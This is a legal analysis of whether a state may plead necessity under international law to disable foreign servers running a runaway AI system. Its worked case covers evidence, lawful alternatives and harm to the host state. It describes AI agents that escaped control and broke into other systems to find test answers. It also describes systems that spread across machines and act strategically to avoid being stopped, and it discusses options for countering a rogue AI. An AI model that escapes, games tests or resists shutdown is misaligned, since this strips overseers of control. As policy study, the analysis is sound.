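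Governments often designate infrastructure as "critical" in advance. In 2014 Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States proposed a common definition, and Schaller reports that all five counted communications, energy, healthcare, transport and water as critical. Some also included banking, food or government facilities. He expects China and Russia to define the category differently and leaves open whether voting machines and voter registers qualify.

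The designation does not settle whether an interest is legally essential. Schaller argues that if each government could decide this alone, it could escape an inconvenient obligation by calling whatever was at stake essential. He cites the legal scholar Sarah Heathcote, who thinks there must be some consensus among states that an interest is essential. A designation still has some value as evidence. If A listed its hospitals and grid as critical years before the emergency, H cannot easily claim that A invented their importance to excuse an operation abroad.

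The German government's *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021), in a passage that CCDCOE reproduces, accepts two ways to show that an interest is essential. A state can show how much the country as a whole depends on the threatened infrastructure, or it can point to the type of harm. Germany always treats protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. The Dutch government is more concrete and names the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system, but only as examples, so the absence of hospitals from its list should not weaken A's case.

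A should describe its interests narrowly. A court can check a claim about emergency care in 30 hospitals against admission records and ambulance logs. "National security" would qualify too, but A would find it harder to show how a system on 400 rented servers threatened it.

### Acting for another state or for humanity

Suppose that A had no agency able to disable the servers, and that only State B, which the system does not threaten, could do it. Article 25 refers to "an essential interest" without specifying whose. The International Law Commission listed the interests of the state, its people and the international community, but not those of another individual state. The Dutch government describes the plea more narrowly, as a way for a state to protect its own interests, and Switzerland similarly refers to a state safeguarding "its essential interests". B therefore probably cannot base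 the plea on the danger to A.

B could instead argue that it is assisting A, but whether that argument works may depend on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. Arimatsu and Schmitt see a sound basis for letting states take countermeasures together, although Estonia and France disagree with each other on this point. B could argue by analogy that states may also act together under necessity, but the analogy is not state practice on necessity. B would therefore take a legal risk that A would not face if A acted alone.

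A danger to everyone is different because the Commission expressly included the interests of the international community. If an AI system were helping someone release an engineered virus, a state could plead the danger to humanity before anyone in its own population fell ill. Human survival would surely count as an essential interest even under Heathcote's test. A government would find it much harder to persuade others that humanity had an essential interest in that government's laboratories staying ahead of a rival's.

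This part of Article 25 could tempt a powerful government to claim that it is acting for all humanity. The Commission noted that Belgium invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, and that the Security Council discussed the intervention without treating it as a plea of necessity as such. The Commission left the lawfulness of forcible humanitarian intervention outside Article 25. That exclusion does not cover a remote operation that falls short of force, so the main safeguard against abuse is the evidence for the danger, which is no more certain because more people would die if it occurred.

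### How serious the harm must be

Tallinn Manual 2.0 requires a threat that would fundamentally interfere with the interest, for example by destroying it or making it largely dysfunctional. Irritation and minor disruption are not enough. The Dutch government likewise excludes damage that is only "an impediment or inconvenience".

A therefore has to explain what it means by the system "disrupting" 30 hospitals. A court might see an inconvenience if the booking software is down and receptionists are using paper, but the harm is clearly serious if ambulances are being turned away and surgeons are postponing urgent operations. The number of hospitals is by itself a poor guide to how serious the harm is, since 30 could be most of a small country's hospitals or a tiny share of a large country's. A should lead with the danger to patients, which on the German view engages an essential interest however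 many hospitals are affected.

A doesn't have to show that anything will be physically damaged. Germany accepts that large-scale functional impairment can be a grave peril. The Netherlands suggests that a state might plead necessity if almost the whole internet became inaccessible or the financial markets suffered severe shocks. Arimatsu and Schmitt discuss an operation that repeatedly cuts a country's power for short periods without damaging equipment. Some governments might not regard that as a violation of sovereignty, in which case the victim couldn't take countermeasures but might still be able to plead necessity.

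Indirect harm counts too if it is foreseeable and reasonably likely. A could include the effects of a blackout on water pumps and telephone networks if its engineers can explain how one failure would lead to the next. Such forecasts are often wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt recall NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyber operation that spread far beyond its intended targets in Ukraine.

Germany adds that the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of a state, the lower the threshold of gravity should be. This makes sense for the severity of the harm. Losing electricity for a few hours can be grave because hospitals, water and communications depend on it, while losing a tax website for a few hours is not.

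Applying the same sliding scale to the likelihood of the harm would be dangerous. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat gravity as a matter of both likelihood and severity. If a more basic interest also lowered the required likelihood, a threat to human survival would need hardly any proof, and a government could disable any powerful AI model on a slim chance of catastrophe. Germany's position does not require this result, because the sentence after its sliding scale is about the kind of harm, and Germany also warns against assuming prematurely that an essential interest is affected. A should use the scale only to argue that a short or partial blackout would be grave enough. Even that argument rests on one government's view, since the Netherlands says that no established standard of seriousness exists.

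### When a danger is imminent

Harm is traditionally considered imminent when it is identifiable, specific and likely to occur in the immediate future. The International Court of Justice loosened this standard in 1997 by accepting that a distant peril can be imminent if its occurrence is already certain and inevitable.

The Tallinn Manual goes further by adopting the "last window of opportunity" standard, which governments and scholars also use in debates about self-defence. Under this standard, a state may act when its last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass, even if the harm is some way off. The Manual gives the example of a state with reliable intelligence that a private group is going to launch a sufficiently severe cyber operation. If the state waits, it may lose the chance to prevent it.

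The standard matters when the response takes time. The system is due to reach the grid at hour 6, so if A's agency needed two hours to disable the servers, its last chance to protect the grid would be at hour 4.

Arimatsu and Schmitt think the standard fits the Court's approach because the Court considered how certain the harm was as well as how soon it would occur. Caroline Foster, another legal scholar, has proposed a similar standard for environmental damage, which can become irreversible decades before it is visible. Schaller objects that the standard makes it easy for governments to claim that they had to act early, and he doubts that it reflects customary law on necessity. He adds that early action makes the rest of the plea harder to prove, since a state must show that a distant harm is sufficiently probable and that nothing else would prevent it.

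Schaller's concern about abuse is justified if a state uses the closing window in place of proof of the danger, because a closing window is not evidence that the harm will come. But a state can first show that the harm is coming and then use the standard to decide when to act. Schmitt himself, writing about self-defence, combined the standard with a very high reasonable expectation of a future attack.

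The table compares the two readings for three AI systems.

| AI system | Is the harm close in time? | Is the last chance to prevent it passing? | Is the peril imminent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already attacking an essential service | Yes | Yes, for the harm still to come | Yes |
| Has escaped control but harmed nobody | Only if evidence points to a specific next step | Possibly, if it is about to spread beyond reach | Usually not, unless it is preparing to attack an essential service |
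| Only judged capable of serious harm | No | A government could say so, but could not show that the harm will come | No |

H might object to the first row by quoting the Commission's remark that "by definition" the peril will not yet have occurred. Arimatsu and Schmitt reply that denying the plea to a state trying to limit harm already under way would be counterintuitive, and the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed. But that reasoning would not apply if the system had finished erasing the hospitals' records and stopped, because disabling it would not restore them.

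A grave and imminent peril is harder to show when the system has escaped. The July incident showed that an escape can lead to real intrusions within days, but the agents involved were looking for the answers to a test. A government that had learned of the escape immediately would have known that a skilled system was at large, but not of any threat to a hospital or a power station.

The argument for acting early is strongest if the system is copying itself, because it may soon be running on machines that nobody can find. But A still needs evidence about what those copies would do. Stolen passwords for the grid operator's network, and records of the system testing them, would probably be enough. Without such evidence, A should treat the escape as a reason to warn the grid operator, block traffic and ask H for consent.

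Judging a system capable is not enough to establish a peril on either reading, because the system might never escape, or might escape and harm nobody. This is so even if, as its opponents may argue, the last chance to act is now because nobody will be able to stop it after it escapes.

### Uncertainty and the precautionary principle

The Commission accepted that experts may disagree about whether a peril exists and how grave or imminent it is, especially in environmental matters and the safety of large structures. Under its test, the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril. The Tallinn Manual adds that a state may act only when a reasonable state would do so in similar circumstances. Neither test sets a numerical threshold for the probability of harm.

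Schaller distinguishes uncertainty about what a person will decide to do from uncertainty caused by a lack of scientific knowledge. Foster would interpret imminence more broadly in the second case, because a danger may exist even though scientists cannot yet prove it.

It is unclear where an AI system belongs in this scheme. If nobody directs it, the harm does not depend on a human decision, so its behaviour might seem closer to that of an untested chemical. But a system that selects targets and adapts to obstacles is also hard to predict for some of the reasons that people are. Schaller discusses the related problem of unidentified code in a computer network, which could be a tool for espionage or the first step in a devastating attack. He sees a resemblance to scientific uncertainty, but warns that reading imminence more broadly for this reason could escalate conflicts. The same warning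 applies to AI, because a broader reading would give governments the most freedom to interfere abroad with the systems they understood least.

The precautionary principle might appear to help A. It holds that where serious harm is possible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply it to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours, but argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. The international lawyer Silja Vöneky similarly says in an interview, Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, that human rights law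 requires states to reduce massive risks even if their probability is low or unclear.

If they are right, A and H would each have to regulate AI within their own jurisdiction, perhaps by requiring tests before release or a reliable way to shut systems down. But the same evidence would not necessarily entitle A to disable computers in H. Domestic regulation mainly burdens people the government governs, while an act defended as necessity burdens a country that has done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to require stronger proof. H could also invoke the precautionary principle against A, because an operation in a building that handles emergency calls could itself cause irreversible harm.

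The principle could also support a different defence. If states do have a duty to regulate AI and H had ignored it, H might no longer be blameless and A could consider countermeasures, but this would not make the peril any more certain.

### Who has to prove what

H would first have to show that A's agency disabled the servers and breached an obligation to H. A would then have to prove the facts supporting its plea. Schaller stresses that a state acting early must substantiate its case thoroughly, and the Netherlands requires the threatened damage to be "imminent and objectively verifiable".

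A court would judge the peril by what was known at the time. A's plea could still succeed even if engineers discovered a week later that a programming error would have stopped the system before it reached the grid. A also could not use records it found afterwards to justify having acted on a guess.

The words "reasonably available" could weaken A's case because they cover evidence that A failed to collect as well as evidence it had. If engineers at the developer, a company in A, knew that the system was about to lose its access to the grid operator's network, H's lawyers would ask why nobody from A's government had called those engineers. The data centre's owner may also hold useful records. A should ask for them and keep a note of the reply, since a court is less likely to blame A for lacking evidence that others withheld.

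State A's intelligence agencies may resist disclosing how they learned of the danger, perhaps with good reason, but the state cannot expect judges to rely on evidence they never see. It should look for ordinary network records that support the same conclusion.

### What evidence a government could offer in 2026

Forensic records are the best place to start because they show what the particular system did. Hospital and network logs can show when it entered, which accounts it used, what it changed and whether it was moving towards the grid. Hugging Face's investigators relied on such records in July. Because logs record only past events, A's analysts would also have to explain why those events supported a forecast of six hours, and say whether another explanation fitted them equally well.

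Developers can supply information that outsiders lack, such as the system's instructions, its earlier behaviour and which safeguards were removed. But they have commercial and legal reasons to be careful about what they publish, so a government with six hours to act would need to speak to the developer directly.

Independent researchers can help check a developer's account, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July incident. Their work is much better evidence about how OpenAI's agents behaved during one week of July than about a different system attacking hospitals.

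Laboratory tests are another kind of evidence. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what models can do in simulated cyberattacks, among other things. If A's system uses a model that has passed such tests, A can show that the system is capable of attacking the grid.

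A success rate of 50% may be enough to support a forecast, because a system can try more than once. If it made ten independent attempts at that rate, the probability of at least one success would be about 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same obstacle may defeat all ten, so A's analysts could not use that figure without knowing why attempts fail.

H could answer that test networks may be easier to attack than a real grid, that researchers sometimes switch safeguards off, and that the version on the 400 servers may differ from the one they tested. Its most important answer would be that a test of ability does not show what a system is about to do. If a model attacked unauthorised targets in 30% of simulated runs, that would be a good reason to watch it closely, but it would not mean that a particular copy had a 30% chance of attacking A's grid that afternoon.

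Faster contact between governments could improve the evidence. *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026) describes the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September to communicate about AI accidents and emergencies. A and H could use a similar line to compare records while there is still time to act.

### Whether present AI systems meet the test

The incidents reported so far suggest that present systems do not meet the test merely because they exist or are powerful. None of them is known to have gravely harmed an essential service. Lee, who takes the danger seriously, writes that the July disclosures suggest AI is "approaching" dangerous thresholds, which implies it has not yet crossed them.

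Warnings from researchers do not establish a grave and imminent peril. The Common Dreams opinion article *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10% within the next decade". In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

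These numbers are alarming and give governments a strong reason to regulate, but they don't identify a peril from any particular system. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and even if the danger is expected to rise sharply, the estimate doesn't show which servers to disable or when. A court would probably find such an estimate too uncertain to establish an imminent peril, as the International Court of Justice found with Hungary's fears about the Danube.

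Some AI systems could arguably meet the test, because it takes little capability to cause grave disruption. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which Arimatsu and Schmitt attribute to North Korea, disrupted medical care in Britain. WannaCry could not devise a new plan when it met an obstacle, but the agents in July could. According to Common Dreams, their attack continued for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm. If a system with those abilities attacked hospitals instead of looking for test answers, the harm could be grave and immediate.

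This second argument is persuasive for a system that is already attacking, or visibly preparing to attack, an essential service. It does not extend to every copy of the same model, because thousands of customers may be using other copies safely while one shuts down an emergency ward.

### The worked case at hour 0 and hour 5

At hour 0, the system is already disrupting 30 hospitals. If A has records of patients losing urgent care, it immediately meets this condition for the hospitals, without relying on the "last window of opportunity" standard, the precautionary principle or a claim to be acting for humanity.

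The threat to the grid is less certain at that point. Six hours is soon enough to be imminent, and losing the grid would be grave, but A has only a forecast. If the forecast is based only on the system's present rate of spread, it is probably too weak. If logs show that the system has entered the grid operator's office network and is trying to reach the control systems, A can meet the condition for the grid as well. Without such logs, A should base its plea at hour 0 on the hospitals and describe the grid as a developing danger.

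By hour 5, the forecast leaves one hour, but the time that has passed does not confirm the forecast. A's analysts must compare it with what the system has done since. If the system has advanced towards the controls roughly as they predicted, A meets the condition for both the hospitals and the grid. If it has made no progress in five hours, they should revise the forecast, and A should rely on the hospitals alone, provided that their patients are still in danger.

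Waiting until hour 5 would therefore give A better evidence about the grid but might leave too little time to protect it. A should find out at hour 0 how long its agency needs to disable the 400 servers. If it needs two hours, A has to decide by hour 4 with the evidence it has by then.

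## Showing that disabling the servers is the only way

Even if State A can prove the danger to its hospitals at hour 0, its plea of necessity fails if it had a lawful way to end that danger. Under the International Law Commission's rule, the plea fails even if the lawful option was more expensive or less convenient, as treating river water would have been for Hungary. In the six hours before the system is due to reach its grid, A must therefore look for lawful alternatives while preparing an operation that it may turn out to have no right to carry out.

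### What "only way" means

The most useful discussion of the words "only way" is in ICSID's *Enron Corporation and Ponderosa Assets, L.P. v. Argentine Republic* (2010), an annulment decision in a dispute over Argentina's financial crisis. ICSID is the World Bank's centre for arbitration between investors and states, and its annulment committees can set aside awards for certain serious flaws. The arbitrators had rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because they preferred the evidence of an economist who thought the government had other options. The committee annulled that decision. It reasoned that an economist can say that other policies existed, but not whether they were alternatives in the legal sense. The same reasoning applies to engineers in A or H who say that there was another way to stop the system.

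The committee then listed questions that the arbitrators should have answered, but did not answer them itself. One was whether "only" should be read literally, so that a state can plead necessity only if no other measure was possible. Argentina objected that a government can almost always respond to an economic crisis in more than one way. On another reading, the state loses the plea only if it could have acted lawfully or committed a less serious breach, so if every available measure is unlawful, it may take the least serious one.

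The literal reading gives an odd result for A. Its agency can stop the system by disabling the 400 servers or by cutting off the whole building, so neither is the only way. A's plea would fail because it had a gentle method as well as a harsh one, while a state with only the harsh method might succeed. Comparing the breaches avoids this result. It also comes close to the view of Arimatsu and Schmitt, who think that a state must choose the means that does least harm to other states if the options are roughly equally likely to succeed.

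The committee also asked whether a lawful alternative rules out the plea even if it is less effective. It imagined an unlawful measure with a 90% chance of being 90% effective and a lawful one with a 50% chance of being 60% effective, which gives them an expected effectiveness of 81% and 30%. The Commission's rule about cost does not settle this case, because a measure that will probably fail has a more serious problem than cost or inconvenience. But if any difference in effectiveness were enough to justify the unlawful measure, a skilled cyber agency could nearly always claim that its own operation would work better than telephoning the data centre.

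A reasonable compromise is to count a lawful measure as an alternative to disabling the servers if a careful government would trust it to protect the interest at stake. If the lawful measure had a 95% chance of success and disabling the servers had a 97% chance, A would have to choose the lawful measure. If the chances were 30% and 81%, few governments would trust the lawful measure to protect hospital patients. No agreed rule covers the cases in between. Often A can avoid the problem by trying the lawful measure first, and has to choose only if the attempt would use up the time needed to disable the servers.

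Finally, the committee asked who decides and by what test. A court could use everything known by the date of its judgment. It could instead ask what a reasonable and suitably qualified decision-maker would have concluded from the information available at the time. Or it could allow the state a "margin of appreciation" and ask only whether the state could reasonably have believed that it had no alternative.

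The reasonable decision-maker test suits a decision made within hours. A court judging with hindsight might hold it against State A that the developer's engineers found a shutdown command a week later. A margin of appreciation seems too generous when a frightened government is acting against a blameless one. The reasonable decision-maker test also matches how a court judges the peril, which is by the evidence reasonably available when the state acted. The test is still demanding, since a qualified official would know that data centres have emergency contacts and would call them.

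### Measures at home and requests to companies

A should start on all the alternatives at hour 0, because trying them one after another could take more time than it has. It should also record whom it asked, when, and what they answered.

The measures at home come first because A controls them. It can block traffic from the data centre, change passwords and disconnect the grid's control systems from other networks. Blocking the data centre may not be enough if the system works through a relay elsewhere, as the agents did in July. Disconnecting the control systems is more promising because it does not depend on where the attack comes from. The grid operator might have to send staff to substations and run equipment by hand for two days, which could cost A far more than 3 million euros. Under the Commission's rule, that expense does not excuse A from using this measure. If the grid can run safely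 this way until H's court order takes effect, A cannot plead necessity to protect the grid.

The hospitals are a harder case because disconnecting them from the internet might stop the attack but might also cut doctors off from patient records and test results. If staff can work safely on paper, disconnecting is merely inconvenient and A must do it, but if patients would come to harm, it doesn't safeguard the interest. The answer may differ between hospitals, so A should ask each of them. If 22 could disconnect safely and eight could not, A could base its plea only on the eight.

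Next, A should ask the developer to withdraw access. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes how quickly this can happen. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

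This method works when the developer controls access to the model. A system with its own copy of the model's files on rented servers may keep running after the developer closes every account. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq similarly distinguishes cloud services, which a provider can disconnect, from software on a customer's own equipment, which is harder to reach. A should therefore ask the developer whether the copy in H depends on anything the company still controls. Because the developer is in A, A can also use its own law to compel an answer. If A has no law that allows this, a court may be unsympathetic, since A could have passed one.

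The owner of the data centre could simply suspend the account that rents the 400 servers. The main example in *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) is Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union put Nayara on a sanctions list in July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services just before a hearing. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU specifically ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off or to reconnect it. He thinks Microsoft was probably being cautious about rules that treat services as "economic resources".

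Microsoft cut off a customer in another country, and later reversed the decision, without any government entering a computer there, so suspension by the provider is a serious alternative to A's operation. But Microsoft had days to decide and was protecting itself against a breach of sanctions. A company that receives an urgent call from a foreign government may worry more about being sued by its customer. According to Mondaq, most technology contracts let a provider suspend a service if providing it would be unlawful, usually without liability. A should therefore give the owner a legal reason to act as well as the technical evidence, and ask H to confirm that it doesn't object.

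Lawful measures can also do more damage than unlawful ones. Christakis notes that Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt in 2022 although it was solvent, after sanctions on its Russian parent led banks to block its accounts and digital providers to stop serving it. In the worked case, the owner might offer to switch off the whole building, at a loss of 60 million euros to others. If that offer counted as a lawful but costlier alternative, A could not plead necessity for disabling 400 servers at a loss of 3 million. To avoid this result, a court should count only extra costs that fall on the acting state, as the extra costs did in Hungary's case. A can reduce the risk of this result by asking the owner to switch off only the 400 servers.

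### Orders and help from other governments

If the owner refuses, A can ask the owner's home state, State I, to order the owner to act. State I would need a legal power to do so, and Perez finds that such powers are scarce. He surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. Governments may have to improvise, as the United States did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

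H has told A that a court order will take 48 hours, so A should ask whether a minister, regulator or police force can act sooner. According to Perez, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows intelligent information services to be shut down in an emergency. According to Mondaq, a proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of the data centre running it, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. H may have a similar power, which might let it act in less than 48 hours.

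A could also ask for less. A judge or regulator who will not order a customer's property deleted may agree to pause 400 servers until the full hearing. If H can arrange this before hour 6, A has a lawful alternative and loses the plea.

Legal authority may not be enough. Perez examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and retained 1,213. In about 80% of those, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for agentic systems was usually technical capacity, not legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so these figures are rough. But H might obtain its order and have nobody who can carry it out. A should therefore offer its own engineers, working under H's authority. H could refuse, but that would help A show that it tried.

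Other states may offer help too. Suppose State B can decrypt the hospitals' files within three hours. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that most of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts would deny A the plea if it had a feasible offer of lawful help. A minority thought A need consider only its own capabilities. The majority's view fits Article 25 better, because B's help would protect the hospitals without breaching anyone's rights. A government may be reluctant to let foreign technicians into its hospital networks, but on the majority's view it has to accept that inconvenience too.

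Diplomatic channels can shorten every step except stopping the server itself. If A and H have no emergency line like the one the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, A may lose an hour finding someone in H who understands the request and has the authority to answer it.

### Asking the host state and giving notice

Article 25 does not separately require the acting state to warn the host state. In practice, the acting state must still contact the host state, because it can hardly prove that the host state would have been too slow if it never asked it to act.

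Schaller suggests using the duties in the 1969 convention on intervention against oil pollution on the high seas as a starting point for cyber emergencies, although the convention does not apply to data centres. Governments adopted it shortly after the *Torrey Canyon* incident. Schaller notes that it requires a state taking measures to consult other affected states and private parties, and then to notify them and the relevant international bodies of the measures.

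In its request, A should identify the 400 servers and include the evidence linking them to the hospitals. A should state what it wants H to do, by when, and what A intends to do if H cannot act. A should also ask whether H can reroute its emergency calls. Silence from H would help to show that H offered no alternative, but it would not amount to consent.

A may fear that a warning would reach the system or the people running it. This fear has some basis, since Perez argues that a sufficiently capable system can act strategically to avoid interruption. But a general worry about leaks does not justify leaving H uninformed. If A thinks the system is reading H's government email, for example, A can telephone instead. If A has specific evidence that any warning would defeat the operation, it could reasonably delay giving H the details, but only until the servers are off.

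### Whether disabling the servers would work

A has to show that the operation was likely to protect its hospitals and that no other measure was. Arimatsu and Schmitt find no agreed threshold for how likely success must be. Certainty is not required, because almost no emergency would then qualify, but they consider "only some prospect of success" too little. Their practical test is again what a reasonable state would do in the circumstances.

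The suspected copies in two more countries greatly reduce the operation's chance of protecting the hospitals. Suppose A's agency has a 90% chance of stopping the system on the 400 servers, and that for each of the other countries there is a 30% chance that a copy there could take over the attack immediately. If these chances are independent, A's chance of protecting the hospitals is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. A lawful measure with a 50% chance now looks slightly better than the operation, although it would have looked much weaker before A considered the copies.

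A could answer that it can safeguard an interest, as Article 25 requires, without destroying every copy. If the remaining copies are idle and would need two days to regain access to the hospitals, disabling the 400 servers gives the hospitals that long to repair their defences, which would probably be enough. But if a copy resumes the attack within minutes, A has violated H's sovereignty without making the patients safer.

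To find out, A needs the data centre's traffic records. A model's files are very large, so copying them elsewhere should leave traces in those records. A should ask the owner for them in its first call, and should also ask the two other governments what they can see.

OpenAI did not list running a second copy of the model among the uses of the four outside accounts in the July incident. The incident is therefore better evidence that an AI system can spread its activity across other people's machines than that it can replicate itself. Even without replication, stopping the activity at one point may, as Perez warns, leave it running elsewhere. A therefore has to know whether the 400 servers run the system or only pass on its commands.

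If working copies exist, A may need to act in all three countries. It would have to make a separate request to each government and justify each breach separately. It could argue that the three operations together were the only way to end the danger. But if its agency could reach only the servers in H, H could fairly object to an intrusion that had no realistic chance of ending the danger.

For a system that has spread across the world, the prospects are much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a system threatened humanity. He examined three options:

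- Nuclear detonations at high altitude would create electromagnetic pulses that might damage the computers and power lines the system needs. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so the effect on data centres is highly uncertain. The damage to society would be enormous, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack.
- A global internet shutdown could slow the system's spread and coordination. It would also disrupt essential services, and is unlikely to be fully effective because the internet has so many alternative routes.
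- Specialised AI tools could hunt the system or compete with it for computing resources. These are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has spread this far. He calls on governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one. He describes his analysis as preliminary. He assumes that the system has spread or is likely to, and does not test whether present systems could do so. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they are probably an important part of any overall strategy. His findings therefore greatly weaken a plea of necessity for a drastic global measure, which would probably fail, but not a plea for disabling 400 servers before a system has spread. The nuclear option would in any case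 be a use of force, which the plea probably cannot cover.

As a system spreads, the danger becomes graver, but any single operation becomes less likely to end it. A's claim that it has only one way to protect itself is most convincing early on, when the evidence of the danger may still be weak. The plea becomes harder to use as the threat grows because a state cannot remove a danger in twenty countries by disabling servers in one of them, and an operation in all twenty would be far more likely to succeed if their governments agreed to it.

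### Limits on the scope and length of the operation

The same condition limits what A may do once it has shown that it must act, because the plea covers only what is strictly necessary. If pausing the system's processes would protect the hospitals, A may not erase the disks. If disabling 400 servers is enough, A may not interfere with anything else in the building.

The condition also limits how long A may act. When H's order takes effect at hour 48, H can keep the system off by lawful means, so A's operation is no longer the only way to protect A's hospitals. The operation would have to end sooner if the owner suspended the account or the hospitals fixed the flaw that let the system in. A should therefore check every few hours whether a lawful alternative has become available.

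These limits make cutting off the whole building hard to defend. If the 12-hour cut began at hour 6, it would end at hour 18, 30 hours before H's order. The system could then resume its attack unless someone had removed it during the cut. Extending the cut to all 42 hours would cost others 210 million euros if losses continued at the same rate. A could defend the cut only if it could not enter the 400 servers separately and had a definite plan for the 12 hours.

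### The worked case from hour 0 to hour 48

If, as before, A's agency needs two hours to disable the 400 servers, A has until hour 4 to find an alternative that would protect both the hospitals and the grid.

| Alternative | What A knows or must find out | When it defeats the plea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking traffic and disconnecting systems | A can start at hour 0. The grid operator and each hospital must say whether they can work safely while disconnected. | If they can do so until hour 48 |
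| Withdrawal by the developer | The company is in A, but may not control the copy in H. | If it can stop that copy in time |
| Suspension by the data centre's owner | The owner can switch off the 400 servers, but needs evidence and a legal reason. | If it agrees in time |
| An order from State I | I may have no suitable power. | If I can make the owner act in time |
| An order from H | The court order takes 48 hours. H may have a faster procedure. | If H can pause the servers in time |
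| Help from another state | Someone may be able to restore the hospitals' systems. | If the help is lawful and would work in time |

If none of these has produced a result by hour 4, and some hospitals cannot disconnect without endangering patients, A can make a good case that disabling the 400 servers is the only way to protect those hospitals. A must leave the grid out of its plea if the operator can run the grid safely by hand until hour 48.

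Copies of the model on other servers could still defeat the plea. An unconfirmed suspicion that such copies exist should not defeat it if the records show that the attack on the hospitals comes from the 400 servers and contain no sign that anyone has copied the model's files elsewhere. If the hospitals are already receiving commands from all three countries, A should not disable the servers in H alone unless it can show that this would reduce the harm to patients.

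## Weighing the interests of the host state and of others who use the servers

By hour 4, State A may have run out of lawful alternatives while patients are still in danger. Its plea can still fail because of the harm the operation would do to other people, such as someone in State H who needs an ambulance. Article 25(1)(b) in the UN General Assembly text excludes the plea if the act would "seriously impair an essential interest" of any state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

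### A ceiling or a comparison

The wording limits the harm that A may do to others, and the limit does not rise with the danger to A. If losing the emergency line for 12 hours seriously impairs an essential interest of H, the plea fails whether A is protecting 30 hospitals or 300. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts also treated the condition as this sort of limit and, according to Schaller, called it a "key limitation" on the plea.

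The International Law Commission's commentary points towards weighing the interests against each other instead. In paragraph 17, which Schaller and Sloane both quote, the Commission wrote that the acting state's interest must "outweigh all other considerations", on a reasonable assessment and not just in the acting state's own view. If comparison is the whole test, harm to H counts against A, but a greater danger to A can outweigh it.

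The two readings can give different answers, as these invented operations show.

| Operation | Ceiling | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It saves 1,000 lives in A but stops card payments throughout H for a month. | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| It keeps one small hospital in A open but costs businesses in 20 countries 5 billion euros between them. | May pass, if it seriously impairs no state's essential interest | Probably fails |
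| It saves 1,000 lives in A and interrupts a few online shops in H. | Passes | Passes |

A comparison therefore helps A when its own danger is enormous, and hurts A when many smaller losses add up.

It makes more sense to apply the comparison to harm below the ceiling. A may never seriously impair an essential interest of H, and even when it does less harm than that, it must show that its own interest weighs more. The Commission did not explicitly set out this combination, but an operation that passes both tests meets the condition on either reading. A government might instead merge the readings by arguing that harm is "serious" only in relation to what the act prevents, but then H would have to accept more harm the worse A's emergency became.

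The ceiling looks too strict if an AI system threatens everyone on earth, because it could require letting humanity die out to keep one country's telephone lines open. A could answer that an act does not impair H's interests if H would have been worse off without it. On this view, H is better off losing its emergency line for half a day than not surviving. This argument works only if the system threatens H, and in the worked case A has no evidence that it does.

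### Whether balancing belongs in the plea

Sloane compares the plea to an old problem in criminal law. People are adrift in a lifeboat without enough food or space, and one of them kills another to survive. The killer could argue that the law does not apply there, so everyone may save himself by any means. Or he could accept that the law applies and argue that one death was a lesser evil than several. Sloane thinks the old doctrine of self-preservation resembled the first argument and that Article 25 resembles the second, which he traces to the criminal law of some countries.

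Even in English and American law, balancing has limits. In the English case *R v Dudley* (1884), the court held that desperate circumstances could not justify killing someone. Sloane describes this as the one exception to those systems' general acceptance of the lesser-evil defence. The legal tradition Sloane has in mind therefore compares harms but also seems to limit what the comparison can justify.

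Schaller relies on Sloane's work to question whether the condition is customary law. He finds that neither side in the *Caroline* dispute felt obliged to weigh the two countries' interests, and that the comparison played no part in the Belgian railway case either. Russia did not argue that protecting seals outweighed all other considerations, and Canada made no similar argument when it seized the Spanish trawler. Schaller also shares Sloane's doubts about copying a rule from national law. National legislatures and courts can control how people use a defence of necessity, but Sloane points out that international law has no reliable equivalents.

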